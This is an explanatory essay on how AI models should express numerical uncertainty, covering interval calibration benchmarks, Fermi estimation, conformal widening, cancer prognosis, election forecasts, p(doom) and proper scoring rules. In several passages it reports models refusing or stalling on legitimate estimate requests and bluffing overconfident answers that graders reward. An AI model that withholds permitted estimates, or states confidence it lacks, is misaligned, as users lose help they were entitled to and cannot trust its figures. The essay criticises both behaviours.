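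If a patient with lung cancer asks how long they are likely to live, a model like this can give a useful rough answer, such as "about two years", although a range would be more honest. An estimate such as "You have a 10% chance of being alive in nine years" is much less trustworthy, and is more likely to be too low than too high. Hospitals also should not use such estimates to decide which patients need attention first.

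### A working rule

An assistant should give a single number when the user has to make a decision that depends on it, the question is clear enough that the answer could be checked, and the model's estimates on similar questions are more accurate than the base rate. It should also state what the estimate is based on and what would change it, and use no more digits than the evidence supports.

Assistants often can't tell whether a user has a decision that depends on the answer. Someone who asks "How likely is it that my sale falls through?" may be deciding whether to book a moving van, or may just be anxious. When someone asks how likely something is, an assistant can sensibly assume there is a decision, since an unneeded number usually does very little harm.

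An answer to "Will my sale go smoothly?" can't be checked, because the buyer and seller could disagree afterwards about whether the sale went smoothly. The assistant can instead answer a more precise question, such as whether the sale will complete by the end of March, and tell the user that it has changed the question.

A developer has to test in advance, topic by topic, whether its assistant beats the base rate, using an audit like the one described earlier, because the assistant can't check this during a conversation. A high score on ForecastBench is not enough, because a model could do well there and still give useless estimates about house sales. If the model does no better than the base rate on a topic, it should give the base rate and say that this rate applies to cases in general.

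Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, or steps of roughly ten percentage points. Most assistants should therefore round to the nearest 5% or 10%. They should be more precise about risks close to zero when someone has counted the cases. For example, the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of dying in an operation matters a great deal, and a hospital may have good enough records to distinguish them.

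Four weeks after accepting the offer, the seller asks again. A good answer would be "About 15%. Nearly a quarter of agreed sales fall through, but many of those collapse in the first four weeks, and yours hasn't. A bad survey or a problem with the buyer's mortgage would raise the risk a lot." At 15%, booking the van early is worthwhile if the deposit is less than about 5.7 times the saving. The seller's £600 deposit is three times the £200 saving, so they should book.

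## When to give a range, and how wide

A range is usually the best answer to a question about a quantity or a date, because the user may need to plan for more than one value. It's rarely the best way to give the chance of a single event, since a probability already expresses the uncertainty. Choosing the width is hard because the range has to be narrow enough to help and wide enough to contain the true value as often as the assistant claims it will. Language models usually make their ranges too narrow.

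### Ranges of outcomes and ranges of probabilities

Suppose the seller of the flat asks when the sale will complete. "In about 17 weeks" matches the government's average of around 120 days, but the seller can plan better with "about 17 weeks, and I'm 80% sure it will be between 12 and 26" (the spread is invented). They then know to have somewhere to live by week 12 and to budget for mortgage payments until week 26. The assistant should add that the range assumes the sale goes through, because nearly a quarter of sales never complete.

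A range for the chance that the sale falls through is less useful. If the assistant says "between 10% and 40%", no outcome can show whether it was right, because the sale will either complete or collapse. The range also doesn't help the seller decide whether to book the removal van early. The seller gains £200 − £800*p* on average by booking early, where *p* is the chance of collapse, so only the average value of *p* matters. If 10% and 40% are equally plausible, that average is 25% and the seller would break even on average, the same result as with a single estimate of 25%.

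The range is informative when the seller can learn more before deciding. Suppose the chance will be 10% if the buyer's survey is clean and 40% if it finds a problem, and the two results are equally likely. Booking today gains nothing on average. Waiting for the survey and booking only if it's clean gains £120 half the time, or £60 on average, provided the discount is still available. The best answer is therefore "about 25%, but the survey will move that to 10% or 40%".

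Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, similarly recommends giving a precise number and saying how firm it is, rather than making the number vaguer. Someone who puts the chance of a UN famine declaration in South Sudan at 12% may be tempted to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming to claim accuracy to the nearest percent.

"Between 20% and 35% of sales like yours fail" is an ordinary range for a quantity, though it also contains two percentages. It describes many sales, so you can check it against records.

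### Building a range from rough factors

Suppose someone who wants to start a removals firm asks how many homes change hands each year in a town of 100,000 people. If the assistant can't look this up, it can make a Fermi estimate, which breaks a quantity into factors that are easier to guess. For each factor, the assistant picks a range that it's 80% sure contains the true value, with a 10% chance that the value is below the range and a 10% chance that it's above.

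| Factor | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per home | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| Share of homes in private ownership | 60% | 90% | 73% |
| Years between sales of the same home | 10 | 30 | 17.3 |

Each middle value is the square root of the product of the low and high values, which suits factors that are multiplied or divided. The central estimate is 100,000 ÷ 2.45 × 0.73 ÷ 17.3, or about 1,700 sales a year.

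Combining all the values that make the answer small, then all those that make it large, gives a range that is too wide. Three people per home, 60% and 30 years give 667 sales, while two people, 90% and 10 years give 4,500. To reach either end, all three guesses would have to be badly wrong and shift the answer in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each factor has a 10% chance of falling beyond the value used to get 667, the chance that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

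A better method allows for errors that partly cancel. For each factor, let *f* be the square root of high divided by low, which is how many times too big or too small the middle value might be. The combined figure *F* is then

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + (\ln f_3)^2}$$

Here the three values of *f* are 1.22, 1.22 and 1.73, which makes *F* 1.86. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by 1.86 gives an 80% interval of about 930 to 3,200. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range from 667 to 4,500 would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The all-extremes range becomes more excessive as the number of factors grows. With five factors, each known to within a factor of two either way, its top is 1,024 times its bottom. The ratio should be about 22.

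The extra width could affect the decision. If the firm needs at least 800 sales a year in the town to survive, the chance of selling too few is about 5%. Someone who read 667 to 4,500 as an 80% interval would think that chance was about 15%.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. For example, if towns with few privately owned homes also have larger households, two of the errors tend to push the answer the same way, and the range should be wider.

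The last step is to compare the result with something known. The UK has about 1.2 million housing transactions a year and 69 million people, or roughly 1,700 sales per 100,000 people. The close agreement is partly luck, but if the estimate had come out at 17,000, the assistant would have known to look for a mistake.

Even a careful estimate of this kind gives the user limited information. *OpenEstimate* found that the distributions six leading models gave for unknown quantities were about as informative as five samples of real data. If that holds here, the user would learn about as much from the actual sales figures for five randomly chosen towns as from the model's estimate.

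### How often models' ranges contain the truth

The usual test of intervals is coverage, the share that contain the true value. A model's 90% intervals should have coverage of about 90%.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search a collection of older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its intervals containing the true value, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. All the models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but the intervals were still too narrow to reach 90%.

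In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that small commercial models' 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time on Fermi questions from a school science competition. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level barely changed its coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. The answer key may contain errors. For example, it gives about 10<sup>13</sup> as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but dividing the state's area by a penny's gives about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Such errors make models look more overconfident than they are, though about a third of the key would have to be wrong to explain the whole shortfall at 99%.

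The worst results are in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models for population statistics such as disease rates and salaries. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The wording of the questions may explain some of the low coverage. One question asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without defining "extremely high", and requested a "95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually describes sampling error alone. But the models' central estimates were also far off on US health data, with a median of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%.

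In the same study, a third of GPT-5-mini's replies at the lowest reasoning setting contained no usable interval. Across the models, most such replies were refusals or requests for clarification, although many of DeepSeek's were empty because it had used up its reasoning allowance.

Models can give poor intervals even when they have data to analyse. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) had models write code to estimate causal effects from synthetic datasets. Poor interval coverage helped put GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B near the bottom of the rankings on the noisier data.

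There is much less evidence about dates. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) includes both dates and quantities in its benchmark, but it took a single answer from each model and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. It tested only small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and almost all had close to the maximum possible error on dates. Only four of the questions used to compare all the models were about dates.

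### Prompts that help

The simplest improvement is to state the interval's probability in the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a 90% interval instead of leaving the level open, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68% to 75% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67% to 74%. Background information generally helped too, as did news searches, especially for weaker models.

More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% in the news test but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and web search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate on their population questions.

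Asking a model for several estimates at once to get a wider range can make the central estimate worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models problems in which they had to update a probability on new evidence. Asked directly, they were off by 5.1 percentage points on average. The error rose to 7.8 points when they gave several estimates, and to 10.5 when they also had to weight each one. When they first did a short arithmetic calculation, it fell to 0.8. On a different task, combining the success rates of two groups, weighted estimates did better than a direct answer, mainly because of one model. Arithmetic removed the error on that task completely. Jhang didn't measure whether the spread of the estimates contained the correct answer.

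Another approach is to have the model assign a probability to every part of the range. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites evidence that people's intervals become less overconfident when they have to do this. For the removals question, a model could give the chance of fewer than 500 sales, of 500 to 1,000, and so on, and then derive the interval from those probabilities. The evidence comes from people, so a developer should test the method on models before relying on it.

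### Why people like ranges that are too narrow

A range wide enough to be safe may disappoint the person who asked for an estimate. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates of unknown quantities, such as the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. 90% of respondents preferred "140–150" to "50–300" after learning that the answer was 159, which only the wider range included. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people will accept a small error in return for a more informative answer.

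People do the same when they produce estimates. Yaniv and Foster (1997, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*) asked 43 people for 95% intervals on general-knowledge questions, and only 43% of the intervals contained the truth. To reach 95%, the median person would have needed intervals 17 times as wide. For someone who put the US population at 200 to 260 million, that would mean a range from below zero to 740 million.

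Yaniv and Foster point out that a speaker gets credit for a precise estimate right away, while the penalty for a wrong one comes later. The same is true of an assistant whose raters score answers before anyone knows the outcome. Preference training might therefore teach models to give intervals that are too narrow, even if it also rewards vague wording when there is no number. The coverage results are compatible with this but don't test it.

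An essay co-written by Mandelkern argues that narrow intervals needn't be a sign of overconfidence, since a good guess has to be informative as well as accurate. That is a fair defence of someone who says "140 to 150" in conversation, but not of an assistant that says it's 90% sure, because the user will rely on such ranges being wrong only one time in ten. The UN respondents had nothing at stake, whereas a town planning its flood defences does, and it would rather have a wide range that contains the highest water level than a narrow one that just misses it.

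The central value can provide most of the precision people want, so the range can be as wide as necessary. Sometimes, though, no range is both likely to contain the true value and narrow enough to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, and that a "don't know" option let them avoid doing so.

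### Correcting the width afterwards

A developer can also adjust a model's ranges using questions with known answers. Conformal methods widen a range, or blur a statement, until it's wrong no more often than a chosen rate. To get 80% intervals for the time a house sale takes, a developer could:

1. Ask the model for a range, in weeks, for each of 99 past sales.
2. Measure how many weeks outside its range each true answer fell. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
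3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 80th. (The position is the number of cases plus one, times the target coverage, rounded up.)
4. Add that number of weeks to both ends of every new range.

If the 80th result is three weeks, a range of 14 to 20 weeks widens to 11 to 23. If the model's original ranges were too wide, the result is negative and the ranges shrink.

Epstein and colleagues brought coverage close to the target with this method. Hobor and colleagues widened each interval in proportion to its original width, because adding the same amount to every interval makes no sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset.

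The method works even if the original ranges are poor, but it assumes the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pool. Sales during a mortgage crisis would break that assumption. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured the effect on a world model, a system that predicts the results of actions. The coverage of its 95% intervals fell to 89.5% under a moderate change in conditions and 81.3% under a larger one. Giving more weight to the old cases that best resembled the new ones restored coverage, but that requires a good estimate of how conditions have changed.

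Changes to the model can also reduce coverage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), the coverage of Qwen2.5-7B's answer sets fell almost eight points below a 70% target in the worst case when the model ran under different settings from those used for calibration. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration after each update.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A method with 80% coverage overall could have 90% coverage for simple sales and 50% for those that depend on a long chain of other sales. Good coverage doesn't make a range useful, either. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), conformal intervals for the gap between two groups contained the true value in 98 of 100 cases, but they were too wide to show whether the gap was close to zero.

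*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) applies the same idea to words. The system samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and starts from the most common one. It then adds similar answers and writes a vaguer claim that covers them all, using calibration questions to decide how vague to be. If a model's answers to "What is the largest city in the US?" were split between Los Angeles and New York, the system would answer "a coastal city". This is true, but hardly anyone who asked would find it useful, so guaranteeing accuracy can produce the kind of evasive answer an assistant should avoid.

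### What to say with a range

An assistant that gives a range should state the probability that the range contains the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko quote a GPT-5.1 forecast that Montreal will have about 4.76 million people in 2027, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The reader can't tell whether "plausible" means 50% or 95%. For everyday questions, 80% is a sensible level, because the models' ranges in their study fell further short of the requested probability when it was 90% or 95%.

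The assistant should also give a central value, since users may otherwise assume it is the midpoint of the range. The midpoint between 930 and 3,200 is about 2,070, which is 20% more than the estimate of 1,700. A good answer to the removals question would be "About 1,700 a year, and I'm 80% sure it's between 900 and 3,200."

A range too wide to affect the decision doesn't answer the question, even if it's certain to contain the true number. "Between 50 and 50,000 sales a year" doesn't help the would-be owner judge whether the town can provide the 800 sales they need, and a grader should score it as if the assistant had given no number.

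## When to decline, and what to say instead

An assistant should decline to give a number less often than the usual reasons for declining suggest. It should nearly always withhold a guess when only the exact answer is useful. For most of the other reasons, a smaller change is enough, such as making the question more precise or telling the user where a figure came from.

### Questions that nobody could check

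Some questions have no agreed meaning. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a prediction that an invented country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". Nobody could say whether it had come true without a deadline and a definition of a crisis. Adding a percentage wouldn't help, because "a 30% chance of a crisis soon" is just as hard to check.

The usual remedy for a vague term is to choose a precise definition, but that can change the question so much that the answer no longer matters. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed but thought the figure meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by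 exam results in maths, physics and computer science. An assistant that repeated the figure without the definition would mislead the user.

An assistant that answers a narrower question than the one asked should say what it left out. If the question is merely ambiguous, the assistant can usually answer the most likely version. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the assistant to list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. OpenAI counts stopping to ask which one the user means as a violation.

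The fact that nobody will ever learn the answer is a weaker excuse for not giving a number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, considers whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We have almost no evidence and no prospect of an exact count, yet 50% is plainly a good answer.

### When only the exact answer will do

OpenAI's clearest example of a number to withhold is an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The assistant may give the hash of "hello" from memory, because that hash appears in many programming tutorials. If a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", which the assistant hasn't memorised, it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate it. Saying "I believe it's…" and then giving a wrong hash still violates OpenAI's guidance, even though the answer is hedged.

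Each character has 16 possible values, so there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible hashes, and a guess has practically no chance of being right. A hash with 31 correct characters is as useless as a random one, whereas a forecast for the house sale is still useful if it is a few points off.

Few numerical questions are like the hash, where an approximate answer is useless. A seller who asks for the exact completion date would still find "probably mid-March" useful. Phone numbers and booking references are closer to the hash, but even then a guess can be worth giving if it has a decent chance of being right and the user can easily check it. An assistant that is 60% sure of a restaurant's phone number could offer it with that warning, since a wrong call does little harm. It shouldn't do the same with the number of an account the user is about to pay. If the assistant can run code, it should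 calculate the hash.

### Numbers the user may not want

Some people would rather not know their prognosis. Van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, surveyed 524 patients at seven Dutch hospitals. All had a type of incurable cancer with a median survival of a year or less. Between 25% and 31% didn't want an estimate, depending on which estimate the survey offered.

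Of the patients who thought they were very unlikely to die within a year, 45% didn't want to know the risk, compared with 20% of those who thought death was very likely. An assistant that volunteers survival figures could therefore do the most harm to the people least prepared for them.

None of this justifies refusing to answer patients who ask, and most of the Dutch patients wanted to know. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites a US study of 590 patients with metastatic cancer in which 71% wanted to hear their life expectancy and only 17.6% recalled a doctor telling them.

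Doctors are poor at guessing which patients want to know their prognosis. In the Dutch study, their guesses agreed with the patients' answers hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An assistant that has seen only a few messages is unlikely to do better, so if the patient hasn't asked, it should check whether they want to know, much as Anthropic's constitution recommends. A simple question is enough, such as "Would it help to hear typical survival figures, or would you rather talk about treatment first?"

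Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that inaccurate or badly explained survival estimates could cause psychological harm, and that insurers or clinicians could use them to deny care. They note that doctors often avoid giving precise prognoses because their tools are inaccurate or unavailable, so if an assistant declines to give an estimate, the patient may not get one anywhere else.

Giving a range reduces the danger. *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, which studied predictions for people with incurable cancer, calls a bare answer such as "6 months" misleading and unsympathetic. It recommends a range from half the median survival to double it, which covers about half of similar patients. If the median is 12 months, the range is 6 to 24 months, with about a quarter of patients dying sooner and a quarter living longer. The paper puts the best case at three to four times the median, or three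 to four years. For the same median, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2024), in a correction to their paper on explaining life expectancy, give the worst case as less than 3 months.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

If an assistant tells thousands of customers that their bank may fail, enough of them could withdraw their money to make it fail. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to the risk. A forecast of *p* is then accurate only if *p* = 5% + *p*/2, which gives 10%, so even an accurate forecast would double the bank's risk of failing.

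Election forecasts may have a milder effect. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. In an article for Good Authority, one of the three researchers notes that forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning in 2016, when she lost, and asks whether such figures contributed to the widespread confidence that she would win.

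Part of the problem may be that people confuse a chance of winning with a share of the vote. In a two-candidate race, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2.4 points, has about an 80% chance of winning. A supporter who reads "80%" as a landslide may not bother to vote. An assistant can reduce this risk by also giving the expected vote share.

These forecasts also have less evidence behind them than their precision suggests. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, in a paper quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that presidential elections are too rare to provide enough data to test the forecasters' skill. An assistant should mention this when it quotes such a forecast.

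Most answers an assistant gives can't have this effect, because the person who hears them has little influence over the outcome. The flat's buyer, for example, will never see the seller's 25%. An assistant should worry only if many people will hear the same figure and can together change the result. Even then, refusing achieves little if the forecast is already in the newspapers. The bank is the strongest case for withholding a figure, and the assistant can still help a worried customer by explaining whether deposit insurance covers their savings.

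### Guesses that sound like calculations

The last objection is that a percentage can make a guess sound like a calculation. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that listeners assume an expert's probability came from some well-understood procedure. Most probabilities they hear, such as rain forecasts and the odds for an operation, do come from one. If your financial adviser said your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing, you'd probably be angry, even if the figure was an honest opinion. Users may be even more likely to assume that a computer's figure was calculated.

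Valentine's main example is p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Harford asks what a sensible estimate of it would look like. Forecasters normally set a deadline and wait to see who was right, but if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to check it.

Harford also doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a discussion about AI. An accurate forecast can still be useless, as a mainframe computer company found when it carefully predicted world demand for computing power. It hadn't seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. This is a reason for an assistant to suggest a better question, such as which kind of computer customers will buy, rather than refuse.

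Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case against putting a number on the risk that AI causes human extinction. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Car insurers can estimate risk from records of past accidents. Scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There are no similar past cases of human extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, and success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

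The estimates vary widely as a result. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never says less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to have a 95% chance of showing that the other forecaster was better.

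That figure is so high because it is based on two forecasters answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough, with only about 800 of them on events less than 1% likely. An AI system could easily answer that many. But its record on ordinary rare events might still be a poor guide to how well it would forecast an unprecedented one.

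Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A commenter on their essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

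### The defence of subjective probability

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that people make the same kind of guess when they use words. An expert who calls a Mars landing before 2050 "very unlikely" has made a judgement without a formula, and "about 5%" expresses that judgement more clearly.

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. You would give heads a 50% chance for a fair coin, and also for a coin you think is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the estimate can ask.

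Alexander argues that a good forecaster's 17% has all the useful properties of a probability, though some critics say these figures aren't real probabilities. Such figures are well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on them would do better than one who guessed. If critics object to the word "probability", Alexander is happy to call the number a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

This is a good defence of numbers from forecasters with a track record on similar questions. It's less convincing for p(doom), because nobody has shown that anyone's estimate has those properties. Alexander argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, and that if this seems too high, we must know something relevant. But the 50% comes from dividing the future into two outcomes. If we divide it into extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither, the same reasoning gives extinction a probability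 of one third.

Alexander and Valentine can both be right, since a probability needn't convey how much evidence there is, but many listeners will assume that it does. Users who don't know this won't think to ask, so the assistant should say whether it calculated the figure, looked it up or guessed:

- **Looked up:** "TwentyCi reports that 23.7% of agreed sales fell through in early 2026."
- **Calculated:** "I get about 16% after removing the sales that usually fail in the first four weeks."
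- **Guessed:** "My guess is 35%. I don't know of any data on how this reform would affect sales."

Valentine warns that when someone quotes a number out of context, they rarely include a long explanation that came with it, so the label should be close to the figure. The label also has to be true. An assistant can see whether it ran a search during the conversation, but it may not know where a remembered figure came from. If it can't identify a source, it should say so.

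A general warning is a poor substitute for labels on individual figures. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants a standard disclaimer and others a fuller explanation of the risks of using language models for health information. The fuller explanation reduced trust but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on the models. The experiment didn't test labels on individual figures, but such labels at least show users which numbers to doubt.

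### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that a person with poor evidence may be right not to settle on a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with one you know nothing about. Assigning 50% to both hides the difference in evidence. Defenders of imprecise probabilities instead represent a belief as a set of probabilities. The set contains only 50% for the first coin but could run from 0% to 100% for the second.

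Probability ranges can also explain a common pattern of choices. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both choices make sense if the person treats the chance of blue as anything from 0 to two thirds and prefers bets with known odds.

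Elga, who thinks that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, replies with two bets. The first wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it's true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. The first is worthwhile if the claim's probability is below 60%, and the second if it's above 40%, so a person with a precise probability will always take at least one. Someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80% could reasonably turn down each bet and so miss the guaranteed $5.

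That person could avoid the problem by always betting according to the midpoint, 45%, but they would then be acting as if they had a single probability. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue against Elga that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

### What a useful refusal contains

When an assistant declines to give an estimate, it should tell the user what information is missing and what would make an estimate possible, and give a base rate or a bound if there is one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen as violations. In the approved reply, the assistant says that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medication.

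*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) shows how to give bounds when much of the evidence is missing. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one side has a star and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A single estimate based on the visible sides would be 1/3. An assistant that doesn't want to commit to 1/3 can still give the bounds and say that seeing the other three sides would give the exact chance.

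Suppose someone with advanced cancer asks how long people in their position usually live. An evasive assistant might reply, "Everyone is different, so I can't say. Your oncologist is the best person to ask." That would fit almost any medical question. A better reply, using an invented median of 12 months, would be:

> "I can't say how long you'll live, but I can give you typical figures. In published studies of people with this cancer at an advanced stage, about half lived longer than a year. Roughly half lived between six months and two years, and some lived three years or more. If you tell me which treatments you've had and how the cancer responded, I may be able to narrow that down."

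Now suppose a user asks for the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. "Experts disagree, and nobody can predict the future" is true but tells them almost nothing. The assistant could instead say:

> "Nobody has a tested way to calculate this, so every figure is a judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for 2100 was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among top forecasters. AI has changed a lot since then, so those figures may be out of date. If you're deciding something, such as where to donate, I can help you work out whether your choice would be different at 0.4% than at 3%."

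If the user still wants the assistant's own estimate, it should give one and call it a guess.

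## Grading answers so that honest numbers win

An assistant that gives its best guess and calls it a guess should score better than one that bluffs or avoids the question. Benchmarks that count only right answers reward bluffing, and raters who can't check a forecast may reward vagueness. To correct both problems, a grader needs a scoring method that rewards a model most for giving its actual estimate, and a rule for scoring replies that contain no number.

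### Paying only for answers above a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. Putting these values into the earlier formula for when an answer beats a hedge gives a threshold of exactly *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A penalty of 2 points, which some accounts of the scheme give for 75%, would make answering worthwhile for any model more than 67% confident.

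In an equivalent version, a wrong answer scores zero and "I don't know" scores *t*. Kalai and colleagues used this version to test four frontier models on factual questions because the incentive is easier to understand. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring and only right answers counted, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer would have reason to drop it. When the prompt stated the rule and a mistake lost 1 point, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

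The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But the models were responding to the suggestion that they abstain rather than to the threshold, since raising it from 50% to 90% with that line in place changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

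Making the model answer every question and letting a program apply the threshold worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the model's response into a probability. At a threshold of 50%, the program kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% of the questions. The program needed suitable data, though, because it could do worse than the models' own decisions when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another.

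The threshold scheme suits questions where only the exact answer is useful, such as an account number. It works poorly for forecasts because the model doesn't have to report how sure it is. At a threshold of 75%, an assistant should reply "your sale will go through" whether the chance is 76% or 99%, but a seller deciding whether to book a removal van needs to know which it is.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

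The Brier score does ask how sure the model is. Suppose an event has a chance *q* of happening and the model states *p*. The expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term depends only on the event, so the model can't change it. The squared term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so a model whose estimate is *q* gets its best expected score by stating *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a score strictly proper, because every forecast other than the honest one has a worse expected score.

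Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. The table shows the expected loss under three scores for an event with a 70% chance. The plain error is the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Stated chance | Plain error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
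| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Under absolute error, a model that thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by answering 100%. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, the expected penalty is lowest at 70%. The Brier score penalizes answers of 50% and 90% equally because both are 20 points from 70%, while the logarithmic score penalizes the overconfident 90% more.

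The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters most for rare risks. If an operation has a 0.1% chance of killing the patient and the assistant says 1%, the expected Brier score gets only 8% worse, while the logarithmic score gets 85% worse. But one event that happens after a forecast of 0% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Graders can avoid this by treating anything below 1% as 1%, but then they can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%. A minimum of 0.01% would work better for surgical risks. For most questions people ask an assistant, the Brier score is good enough and easier to explain.

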